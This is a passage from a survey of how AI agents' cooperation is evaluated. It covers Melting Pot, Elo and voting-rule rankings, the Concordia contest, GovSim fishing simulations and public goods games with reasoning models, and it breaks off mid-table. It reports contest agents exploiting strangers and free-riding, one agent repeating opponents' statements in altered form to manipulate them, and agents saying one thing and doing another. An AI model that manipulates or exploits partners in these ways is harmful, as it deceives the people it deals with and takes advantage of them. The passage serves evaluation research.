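Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones overall, and again only they clearly beat chance in Clean Up. But this time they also had the best average scores in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest. The finding that prosocial training fails in the Stag Hunt therefore does not hold in general. Agapiou and colleagues had changed the scenarios, the algorithms' settings and the number of runs at the same time, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The 2021 results still show that some partners can take advantage of prosocial agents.

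The new version also exposed problems with the rough bounds. In one scenario in each of several cooking games, the random agent beat every trained agent because it kept out of the competent bots' way. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents looked good by comparison, though none had learned to cooperate. A score near 1 may therefore depend more on the reference agents than on the agent being tested.

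### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to train agents with more varied partners. Agents commonly practise with stored earlier versions of themselves, but Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bidirectional Distillation* that this covers only behaviour the agents have already shown. If a group has always played peacefully in Chicken, none of its earlier versions will prepare it for an aggressive stranger.

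Feng and colleagues' method replaces a random part of the group with stand-ins during training. The stand-ins alternately learn to imitate the group's policies and to act differently from them, so their preferred actions can shift to ones the group would rarely choose. Feng and colleagues compared six methods on five scenarios from each of five Melting Pot games, and theirs had the highest focal return in 22 of the 25 scenarios. On Pure Coordination, imitation alone did about as well as practice with stored versions, so much of the benefit there came from training the stand-ins to act differently.

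Feng and colleagues scaled the scores in each scenario so that the best of the six methods got 1 and the worst got 0. A score of 1.00 therefore means only that a method did best of the six. It may not have mastered the scenario or done much better than the next method. In the Melting Pot contest, by contrast, a score above 1 meant beating the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025).

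Yang and colleagues study agents whose partners move out of sight. Their agent keeps an estimate of where its partner is and what the partner is likely to do next. During training, it practises with artificial partners generated by a model that has learned from what both players could see. In October 2026 they reported that their agent had the highest average performance among the compared methods on three benchmarks, including one Melting Pot substrate. On one benchmark with 12 unseen partners, it earned 249 points on the easiest map, compared with 166 for the next best method. On the hardest map, the two best methods earned 25.4 and 24.0, too close to tell apart given the spread of the results. They also tested the agent with people. Because both players receive the same reward, the tests measure coordination without the temptation to defect.

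Language-model agents can approach a stranger by forming explicit guesses about it. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 that writes down hypotheses such as "this player always defects", uses them to predict the other player's next choice, and keeps a value V for each. After every prediction it updates the value:

new V = old V + 0.3 × (r − old V)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. If V starts at 0, successive correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so this takes four in a row.

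The agent played 30 test scenarios in four Melting Pot environments. It beat the trained agents in a cooking game and two games based on rock-paper-scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it sometimes defected against partners that had defected first, then cooperated again once those partners changed their behaviour. OPRE still earned more in that game overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE may have been better at collecting resources, since the GPT-4 agent often walked past nearby ones to fetch others far away. The results aren't fully comparable, because the GPT-4 agent received the rules of the game in its instructions and used ordinary software to plan its routes, while the trained agents had to learn everything from images and rewards.

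*OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, tests much newer language models in games based on Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The agents don't know all the rules, can't talk to one another and keep notes over five trials. The researchers first tested teams of five copies of one model, which resembles the universalization test, and then a mixed team of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and three open models. In the river game, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing for the others, which lowered its own return. In the orchard game, a cooperative agent could not save the apples. Unfamiliar partners can't fully explain that failure, because every team of identical models eventually exhausted the apples too. The study used only three sets of hidden rules per game, so its comparisons between models are tentative.

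Experiments with language models can also avoid unfamiliar partners altogether. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model writes a policy as a Python program, and every player runs the same program. A high score shows that the program works well with copies of itself, but doesn't show how it would do against a program written by someone else.

### Who chooses the strangers?

Melting Pot's designers decided how the unfamiliar partners should behave, so the scenarios test for dangers the designers thought of and could train a bot to represent. An agent may handle free riders, overpickers and unforgiving partners well and still fail against behaviour that nobody specified.

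The mix of strangers also affects which training method looks better. In open Commons Harvest, prosocial OPRE agents averaged 17.1 points over the scenarios with two and six overpickers, and selfish ones averaged 16.4. If the designers had included only the scenario with six, the selfish agents would have come out ahead, 16.7 to 10.4. Neither choice is wrong, but a developer who knows roughly how many uncooperative partners to expect should look at the scenario closest to that number instead of the average.

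Many of the 2021 bots learned with A3C, one of the algorithms under test, so they may resemble the focal agents more than people or language models would. They also don't learn during a test. If an agent kept exploiting a person, that person might leave, complain or find a new way to retaliate, and the agent's high score would not last. The scenarios are public, and Agapiou and colleagues rely on researchers not to train on them.

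Changing both the game and the partners makes a test more demanding but harder to interpret. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot games and tests them on a sixth with pre-trained teammates. If an agent does badly, the cause could be the new rules, the new teammates or both. Melting Pot's protocol avoids this ambiguity by testing agents in the game they trained on.

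Designers could also let a learning algorithm choose some of the partners by training them to lower the frozen focal agents' return as far as possible. This might uncover weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for. But it would not show how often the agents would meet such partners in use, and in a game like Clean Up the worst partner may simply be one that never cleans.

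## Comparing agents across many environments

An agent that spares apples in Commons Harvest may still refuse to clean the river in Clean Up, because the motive for defecting is fear in the first game and greed in the second. Only tests in both games can show whether the agent cooperates in general or just under one kind of incentive. Researchers can group such tests into families of environments that share a theme or rules but differ in map, numbers, incentives or partners.

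Results from several families of environments can also show which skill an agent lacks. If it does well everywhere except where partners change their behaviour midway, it probably has trouble adapting. Such results can also reveal when a remedy for one failure causes another. For instance, prosocial training got agents to clean the river but left them open to exploitation by defectors in other games.

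To say which of two agents is better overall, researchers have to combine results from many environments, and different ways of combining them can produce different winners.

### Success in many environments

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did much to develop the idea of judging an agent by many environments. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) quotes Legg and Hutter's informal definition, "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version covers every environment a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. If the shortest program that produces an environment is K bits long, a standard choice of weight is 2⁻ᴷ. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long then counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

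Nobody can calculate this score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Balduzzi and colleagues add that it may put too much weight on the simplest tasks. The score is also not fully neutral, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in.

Other agents complicate the definition further. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, discuss an early test built on these ideas in which people scored about the same as fairly simple programs. One possible reason is that the test hardly involved other agents, so it did not measure social skill. Adding agents creates a circular problem, because the difficulty of a social test depends on how intelligent the other agents are, and measuring their intelligence requires a test.

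One proposed solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, develops the partners over generations. In the first generation, mostly very simple agents interact in randomly chosen environments. Agents that earn little reward are more likely to be replaced, so each generation should provide more demanding partners than the last. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call the process "apparently intractable" and treat it mainly as a guide to choosing partners.

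In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) adapt the definition to cooperation. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. Their score, the focal return, is narrower because it leaves out the welfare of the others. They relied instead on choosing scenarios in which an agent can do well for itself while helping the group, though an agent may also be able to do well without helping.

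### From raw returns to a single score

Averaging raw returns across games is misleading because each game has its own scale. In the 2021 Melting Pot tests, selfish OPRE agents earned 331 points in one Clean Up scenario but about 7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A 5 percent improvement in Clean Up would therefore raise a plain average more than tripling the return in the Prisoner's Dilemma would.

The rescaling that Leibo and colleagues used for Melting Pot, called min-max normalization, puts the games on a common scale, but the result depends on which returns count as 0 and 1. Suppose researchers take these from the worst and best agents in the comparison, and the worst agent earns 0 in both of these invented games:

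| | Game X | Game Y | Mean score without agent R | Mean score with agent R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 50 points | 6 points | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Agent Q | 40 points | 7 points | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Agent R | 100 points | 0 points | – | 0.50 |

If each game's scores are rescaled to the range of returns among the agents being compared, adding an agent can reverse the order of two others. For example, agent P may lead agent Q on average because P does better in game X, even though Q does better in game Y. If agent R then earns a much higher return in X, the range there widens and the rescaled difference between P and Q shrinks, so Q's advantage in Y can put it ahead. This problem can be avoided by rescaling against fixed references, such as the theoretical limits of each game, if known, or a fixed set of baseline agents, as in Melting Pot.

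Even with a sound scale, the average depends on which tests are in the set. Suppose agent A is excellent in two tests and fails a third, while agent B is mediocre in all three:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean | Mean with a near-copy of test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The near-copy puts B ahead without adding any information about either agent. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that two or even two hundred tasks may look different but test the same skill, and that people can detect the bias this causes only after seeing the results.

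### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, avoid the problem of scale by using only wins and losses. To apply them to a set of environments, researchers can treat each environment as a match that the agent with the higher score wins. If agents i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted chance that i wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, usually 16 or 32 times the difference between the result and the prediction. Two players with equal ratings each have a predicted chance of 0.5, and a win counts as 1, so with a multiplier of 32 the winner gains 16 points.

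In the example above, A beats B in two of three tests, which gives it an Elo lead of about 120 points. Adding the near-copy gives each agent two wins and removes the lead. A second near-copy would put B about 70 points ahead. Elo also ignores the size of a win, so A's heavy loss in test 3 counts the same as a narrow one.

A single rating per player, such as Elo, cannot represent cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance for every pairing, although each result is certain. Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70 percent of games, the second beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60 percent. Elo predicted that the second version would beat the first 59 percent of the time, but it won only 30 percent of their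 games.

Copies of agents also distort Elo ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a strong agent that beats a middling one 55 percent of the time and a weak one 90 percent of the time, while the middling agent beats the weak one 52 percent of the time. With ten copies of the middling agent in the pool, Elo predicts that the strong agent will beat the weak one only 63 percent of the time. Near-copies are common because researchers often enter several versions of one algorithm.

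### Votes and games between tests

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each environment as a voter that ranks the agents, and then applying a voting rule. Like Elo, this needs no common scale. Unlike Elo, it comes with known guarantees about what the rule will do. They compare voting rules on properties that matter for testing:

- **Condorcet consistency**: an agent that beats every other agent head to head, in most environments, comes first.
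- **Population consistency**: if two separate sets of environments agree on a winner, combining them doesn't change it.
- **Clone consistency**: adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change the ranking of the others.

No rule that always names definite winners can have both of the first two properties. Maximal lotteries, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues favour, avoids this limit by giving each agent a probability of winning. Suppose three environments rank agents X, Y and Z as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in two of the three environments. The lottery gives each agent a probability of one third, which reflects this cycle instead of picking an arbitrary winner.

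An agent's rank can depend a good deal on the ranking rule. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that the eventual winner of a contest for language-model agents had, in the previous round, ranked fourth by Elo, joint second by one voting rule and eighth by another.

Nash averaging, the method of Balduzzi and colleagues, goes further and tries to stop copies of tests, as well as copies of agents, from affecting the ratings. It uses a game in which one player picks agents to get a high score and an opponent picks tests to keep the score low. In the example, the opponent can hold A to 0.1 by choosing test 3 but can't push B below 0.6, so B is the safe pick whether the set contains test 3 once or ten times. The full method looks for a mix of agents and a mix of tests that neither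 player would want to change, then rates each agent by its average score over that mix of tests.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores of 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. By 2018 the best programs beat people on the plain average, but under Nash averaging the human baseline tied with them for first place. The researchers concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs of the time and too few that required specifically human skills.

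The method needs scores on a common scale, so the problem of normalization returns. Lanctot and colleagues object that it can discard most of the tests, because the imagined opponent uses only the hardest ones, and that the outcome can be very sensitive to which agents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves point out that it does not let the tester set the weights, and that it misses any difference between environments that does not show up in the tested agents' scores. The method is also hard to extend beyond two-player contests. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a rating method unaffected by copies, notes that earlier extensions to games with many players and mixed interests did not guarantee this property.

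Lanctot and colleagues chose to let repeated tests affect their method's rankings. They argue that otherwise a tester could not indicate that one kind of test matters more than another. This seems right for social dilemmas. If A and B will face situations like test 3 half the time they are in use, then the set with the near-copy is the better one, and B should rank higher. Whether a repeated test is redundant or important depends on how people will use the agent, and no ranking method can infer this from the scores.

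### The Melting Pot contest

The 2023 Melting Pot contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tried to measure cooperative ability across several environments at once. It attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The organizers, Trivedi and colleagues, chose four games from the Melting Pot suite, and every team had to submit agents for all four:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, for eight players, who collect resources that commit them to cooperating or defecting and then seek out a partner.
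- **Clean Up**, for seven players.
- **Allelopathic Harvest**, for sixteen players, who plant and eat berries. The commonest colour ripens fastest, but players differ in which colour they prefer.
- **Territory: Rooms**, for nine players, who claim walls by painting them and can break into one another's rooms. A player who is knocked out cannot return.

Teams first worked with 22 public scenarios. For the final, each team chose up to three of its submissions, which the organizers ran for 80 episodes in each of 51 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Teams had already spent ten days adjusting their agents to scores from 12 of these held-out scenarios. Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1, meaning they beat the best earlier baseline.

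The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using machine learning. In Clean Up, its agents walk to the west wall and line up, and at step 35 the two closest to the water become cleaners while the others pick apples. In Territory: Rooms, each agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour doesn't perform the same sequence, the agent treats it as a stranger and targets it. Other successful teams combined learning with tailored rewards, trained agents on the group's total reward, or wrote rules of their own.

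High-scoring teams often left the background players badly off, especially when the teams' agents followed handwritten rules. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same team remove the only stranger and then share its territory. In a Clean Up scenario, agents from one team start cleaning to get a stranger that returns favours to clean too, then stop and eat while it cleans. Both tactics can raise the focal return.

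The ranking also favored teams with uneven ability. The top two teams did extremely well in some games and very badly in others. Normalized scores have no upper limit, so very high scores in a few games can offset very low ones in the average. A team with scores of 3.0, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1 would average 1.3 and beat a team that scored 1.1 in every game.

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons for later contests. Agents following handwritten rules exploited the difference between teammates and strangers in a way the organizers had not expected, because they had designed the test for learning agents. Ranking teams separately in each game would have prevented a team from winning by doing well in only a few. The organizers should have used several measures of social welfare. They also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

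To check whether unusual episodes had distorted the result, Trivedi and colleagues dropped the best and worst quarter of the runs. The teams stayed in the same order, although the gaps between them shrank. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ranking, but the check does not show whether the score measured cooperation. The winners' scores evidently owed much to skill at recognising teammates and taking advantage of everyone else. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the suite was still unsolved, with room for improvement in most scenarios.

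### Capability profiles

A capability profile replaces the single score with separate estimates of several abilities. In their published analysis, Trivedi and colleagues labelled each scenario by its game, whether the tested agents were residents or visitors, and whether it required defence or flexibility. They then estimated how well each of eight submissions coped with each of these demands.

Their model, called a measurement layout, compares every demand with the matching ability:

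predicted score = f(ability 1 − demand 1) × f(ability 2 − demand 2) × …, where f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The model also allows for random noise. In an invented example, a scenario has a demand of 1 for both defence and flexibility. An agent with a defence ability of 2 and a flexibility ability of 0.5 gets 0.73 for defence and 0.38 for flexibility, so its predicted score is 0.73 × 0.38, or about 0.28. Raising its defence to 10 would lift the prediction only to 0.38. Because the model multiplies the values, a weakness limits the whole score, even when a great strength would make up for it in an average.

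The estimated profiles matched the uneven results. The winning team was strong as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility, but among the weakest of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A team near the bottom of the ranking was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have ignored that team's solution.

To see whether profiles predict anything, the researchers fitted the model to 90 percent of the results and tested it on the rest, repeating this three times. They compared its predictions with a simple guess, each team's average score, and with those of a more flexible statistical model that gives no profile. Errors are on the same 0-to-1 scale as the scores, and the typical errors are the square roots of the published averages.

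| Prediction method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The team's average score | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| Capability profile | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Flexible model without a profile | 0.012 | 0.11 |

Overall, the profile was clearly better than the average, though for one of the eight teams it was no better. The flexible model's larger advantage suggests that the profile misses some of what makes a scenario hard. The test was also small. Each team had 51 scenarios, so each round checked its profile on only about five.

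More importantly, the scenarios used for checking came from the same four games as those used for fitting. The result therefore shows that profiles can help predict how an agent will do with new partners in a familiar game, but not that an agent with a high "flexibility" ability would be flexible in a fifth game. The ability is named after the label on the scenarios, and those scenarios may have something else in common that the agent is good at. This risk is especially high when researchers choose labels after seeing results. Smith and colleagues reduced it by labelling the scenarios before their contest began.

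### How the choice of environments decides the result

Designers make many of the decisive choices before they test any agent. Leibo and colleagues left turn-based games, games involving physics, and games about communication out of the original Melting Pot, so it did not measure an agent's skill at making and keeping promises in words. The contest organizers then narrowed the suite to four games that they considered varied and solvable.

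If every scenario counts equally, games with more scenarios also have more weight in the score. Of the 22 public scenarios in the contest, nine used Clean Up, six the Prisoner's Dilemma, four Territory: Rooms and three Allelopathic Harvest. Clean Up would then make up 41 percent of the score and Allelopathic Harvest 14 percent. Five of the nine Clean Up scenarios feature partners that clean when others do. These five may test different things, or they may be nearly the same test, like the near-copies of test 3.

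General rules for selecting environments can also have unintended effects. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe a requirement that a test should have no dead ends, meaning states where the agent's actions can't change its reward. This is sensible for measuring individual skill, because time spent in a dead end yields no information. But it would exclude the original Commons Harvest, where restraint is worth testing because agents that strip the orchard can earn nothing for the rest of the episode.

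Averaging within each family first, and then across families, would stop a large family from dominating the score, but the ranking would then depend on how the tests are grouped. In the invented example with the near-copy, if test 3 and its copy form one family and tests 1 and 2 are each their own family, A scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63 and leads B, which scores 0.60. If tests 1 and 2 are instead grouped into one family, A scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50 and B leads.

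Testers can at least draw these boundaries and set the weights before seeing any scores, so that they can't adjust them to favour an agent. Publishing the results for each family also helps, because a company that wants agents for a shared fishery has good reason to weight those results differently from one that wants agents for price negotiations.

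## Language-model agents in social situations described in text

The agents in Gathering and Melting Pot learned how to treat one another from the games' rewards. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of bargains, broken promises and overfished lakes. Researchers usually test it without further training. They describe a situation in text, ask the model what it does, and feed the answer back into the simulation.

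A language-model agent's bad results are harder to explain than a trained agent's. When a trained agent strips an orchard, researchers can look for the cause in the orchard's rewards and the agent's training, but a language-model agent may do it because of the model's earlier training, the wording of the instructions or a mistake in arithmetic. Language-model agents also make new tests possible, because they can promise, persuade and complain.

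### The Concordia contest

Concordia is an open-source platform for simulations in text. Its central part is the game master, a language model that reads what each agent is trying to do, decides what happens and describes the result to the agents. The 2024 Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference, used it to test whether agents could cooperate in situations and with partners they had not met. Smith and colleagues, who ran the contest, built it around five situations:

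- **Pub coordination**: friends choose a pub. They want to end up together but prefer different pubs, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling**: merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **State formation**: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win the support of their own villagers.
- **Labour action**: workers decide each day whether to strike. Wages rise only if enough of them do, and a worker who stays on the job earns that day's wage.
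- **Reality show**: contestants talk, then play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

Teams did not submit models. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a fairly small Google model with 9 billion parameters, and a team wrote only the code around it, called scaffolding. In symbols, the agent's policy is

π = LLM(f(o))

where o is what the agent observes and f is the team's code, which turns the observation into a prompt. The code could store memories, do calculations or make the model predict the other agents' moves before choosing its own. The organisers limited how often an agent could call the model, so a large budget was little help.

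The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Participants had two months to practise on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with different times, places, numbers of players and partners. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes a minority of visitors. The five entrants with the highest Elo ratings then played one another and a simple baseline called the rational agent.

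The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Scores varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. Only five agents clearly did better than the baseline. The agent that led the first stage came last of the six finalists by Elo rating, below the baseline, though it ranked fourth under three voting methods. The winner's code instructed the model to look for common ground among the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. The winner finished 102 Elo points above the baseline, which corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the matches between them.

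### Negotiation, persuasion and norm enforcement

Smith and colleagues conclude that some agents negotiated with moderate success, but that agents struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Before the contest, the researchers labelled each situation with the skills they expected it to require. Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions, coordination and negotiation each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

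Negotiation is on that list too, so the contrast is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The persuasion label also applies to every situation except haggling, so its apparent effect could come from anything that makes haggling easier. Haggling has a clear goal, few parties and payoffs that encourage a deal, which may be enough to explain the difference.

There are still reasons to expect persuasion and enforcement to be harder. A striker has to change what several other people do, and their agreement in conversation is not enough. Participants reported that agents often said one thing and then did another. Enforcing a norm also burdens the enforcer while benefiting everyone, so it is itself a social dilemma. The ability profiles support this expectation, since estimated persuasion skill was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline.

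The small model limits what we can conclude from these scores about agents in general. Smith and colleagues found that some agents lost track of their goals or became distracted, which they often attribute to Gemma 2. Several teams also said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, even though both sets used the same five situations. These teams may have fitted their code to the public scenarios.

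### A language model as referee

In Melting Pot, a few lines of code determine whether an agent gets an apple, whereas in Concordia a language model acting as game master determines whether an attempt succeeds, and another language model turns the outcome into a score. Either model's mistakes appear in the results as successes or failures of the agent. An agent might also gain by describing its actions in a way that makes the game master more likely to judge them successful.

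In one haggling transcript, a seller claimed to have paid two coins each for some bruised apples, offered them at one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. Unless that claim was a bluff, the seller was offering to sell at a loss. A language model later summarised the exchange and praised the seller's patience, adaptability and cooperative intent. The summary played no part in the scoring, but a model acting as referee could make the same mistake.

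The designers also decided what counts as cooperation. In the labour dispute, a worker cooperates by joining the strike, which helps the workers at the boss's expense, so a high score there measures loyalty to one side. Smith and colleagues chose situations in which an agent normally does well only by finding gains that others share, so that they could use its own return as a measure of cooperation. Winners of the earlier Melting Pot contest had violated a similar assumption by exploiting strangers. At least one Concordia team tried a similar approach, with an agent that repeated opponents' statements in altered form to manipulate their reasoning.

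### GovSim: a lake shared by language models

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, avoided a referee by giving language models a shared resource governed by simple arithmetic. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month works as follows:

1. Every agent privately chooses how much to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the choices at once and makes them public.
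3. The agents discuss the results freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months.

From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. Over 12 months that gives each agent 120 tons, while emptying the lake in the first month gives them 20 each on average. As in Commons Harvest, agents are tempted to take too much because the whole group shares the damage. If one agent takes an extra ton, the group has to catch 2 tons less the next month to refill the lake, but that agent's share of the loss is only 0.4 tons.

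Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in two other versions, one about a pasture for sheep and one about a river that factories pollute. They ran each model five times in each version, with five copies of the model as the agents. A model's survival rate is the share of its 15 runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average gain per agent (of 120) |
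|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

All these models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for failure may remain relevant for longer.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models separate test questions, including how much to catch when deciding alone. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. A model's score on this test correlated closely with how long its groups survived, which suggests that many groups collapsed because the agents could not foresee the effect of their catches, not only because they were greedy. It was also hard to tell selfishness from lack of skill in the foragers in Yasir and colleagues' Stag Hunt.

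Discussion partly made up for this weakness. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four best models, agents overused the resource by about 22 percent more. With discussion, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. But the agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average gain from 66 to 35. In one of the better runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

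The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. Piatti and colleagues present this as a benefit of moral reasoning, but the sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, which alone would have helped those that were bad at arithmetic. A fairer comparison would give one group only the number and another only the moral question.

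### Later versions of GovSim

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with several of the original models. It confirmed that large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the universalization sentence, while small ones failed without it. The study ran each model only three times per condition, which is enough to check the broad pattern but not to measure survival rates precisely.

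Their new experiments included DeepSeek-V3, which did as well as the best original models, and GPT-4o-mini, which quickly exhausted the lake's fish. When they put both models in one group, the stronger one could lead the weaker one to behave more sustainably. They also translated the instructions into Japanese and built a version in which housemates have to clear away rubbish before it makes the house unlivable.

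By 2026, researchers were using GovSim mostly as a base for other experiments:

- *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the 12 months and the discussions, and uses GPT-4.1 and three other models in groups of three or five. It combines the original measures into one weighted score.
- *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussions and the universalization sentence.
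- *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool.
- *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) has agents govern a GovSim commons through institutions that they can change.

Survival figures from these versions are not comparable with the 2024 table because the rules or the groups differ, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean that the models have improved. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Agents in *OpenSocialJax* exhausted orchards, although they had the harder task of managing without discussion.

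### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Several studies in 2025 found that reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than other language models in public goods games. In these games, players pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. If failures in GovSim come from poor foresight, reasoning models should cooperate more.

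Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a game in which four players each decide once whether to keep their points or give them to a project. The project doubles the points it receives and divides the result equally among the four players, so each point given returns half a point to the giver and 2 points to the group in total. They ran each model 100 times in this game and 100 times in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

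| Standard model / reasoning version | Public goods, standard | Public goods, reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, standard | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The drop was small in the Claude pair, which is perhaps the best-controlled comparison because it uses the same model with and without extended thinking. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model can be selfish without special training in reasoning.

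Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation fell from 96 percent with no added steps to 33 percent with fifteen. Some of the drop may come from the content of the steps rather than from longer reasoning, because GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, until their cooperation rates were nearly equal. In groups with two of each, overall cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50, so o1's influence was stronger. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed fishing groups, by contrast, the model that did better could improve the other's behaviour. Those agents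 could talk to each other, and the weaker model's main problem may have been poor planning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested longer games in which agents could reward and punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. If agent i contributes cᵢ and its group has N members, its earnings before sanctions are

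πᵢ = 20 − cᵢ + 1.6 × (sum of the group's contributions) / N

With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver. Agents in the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens to spend. Each of these tokens could either give another agent 1 token or take 3 away. Each agent would end a round with 40 tokens if no one contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything.

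| Players | Average contribution | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
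| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

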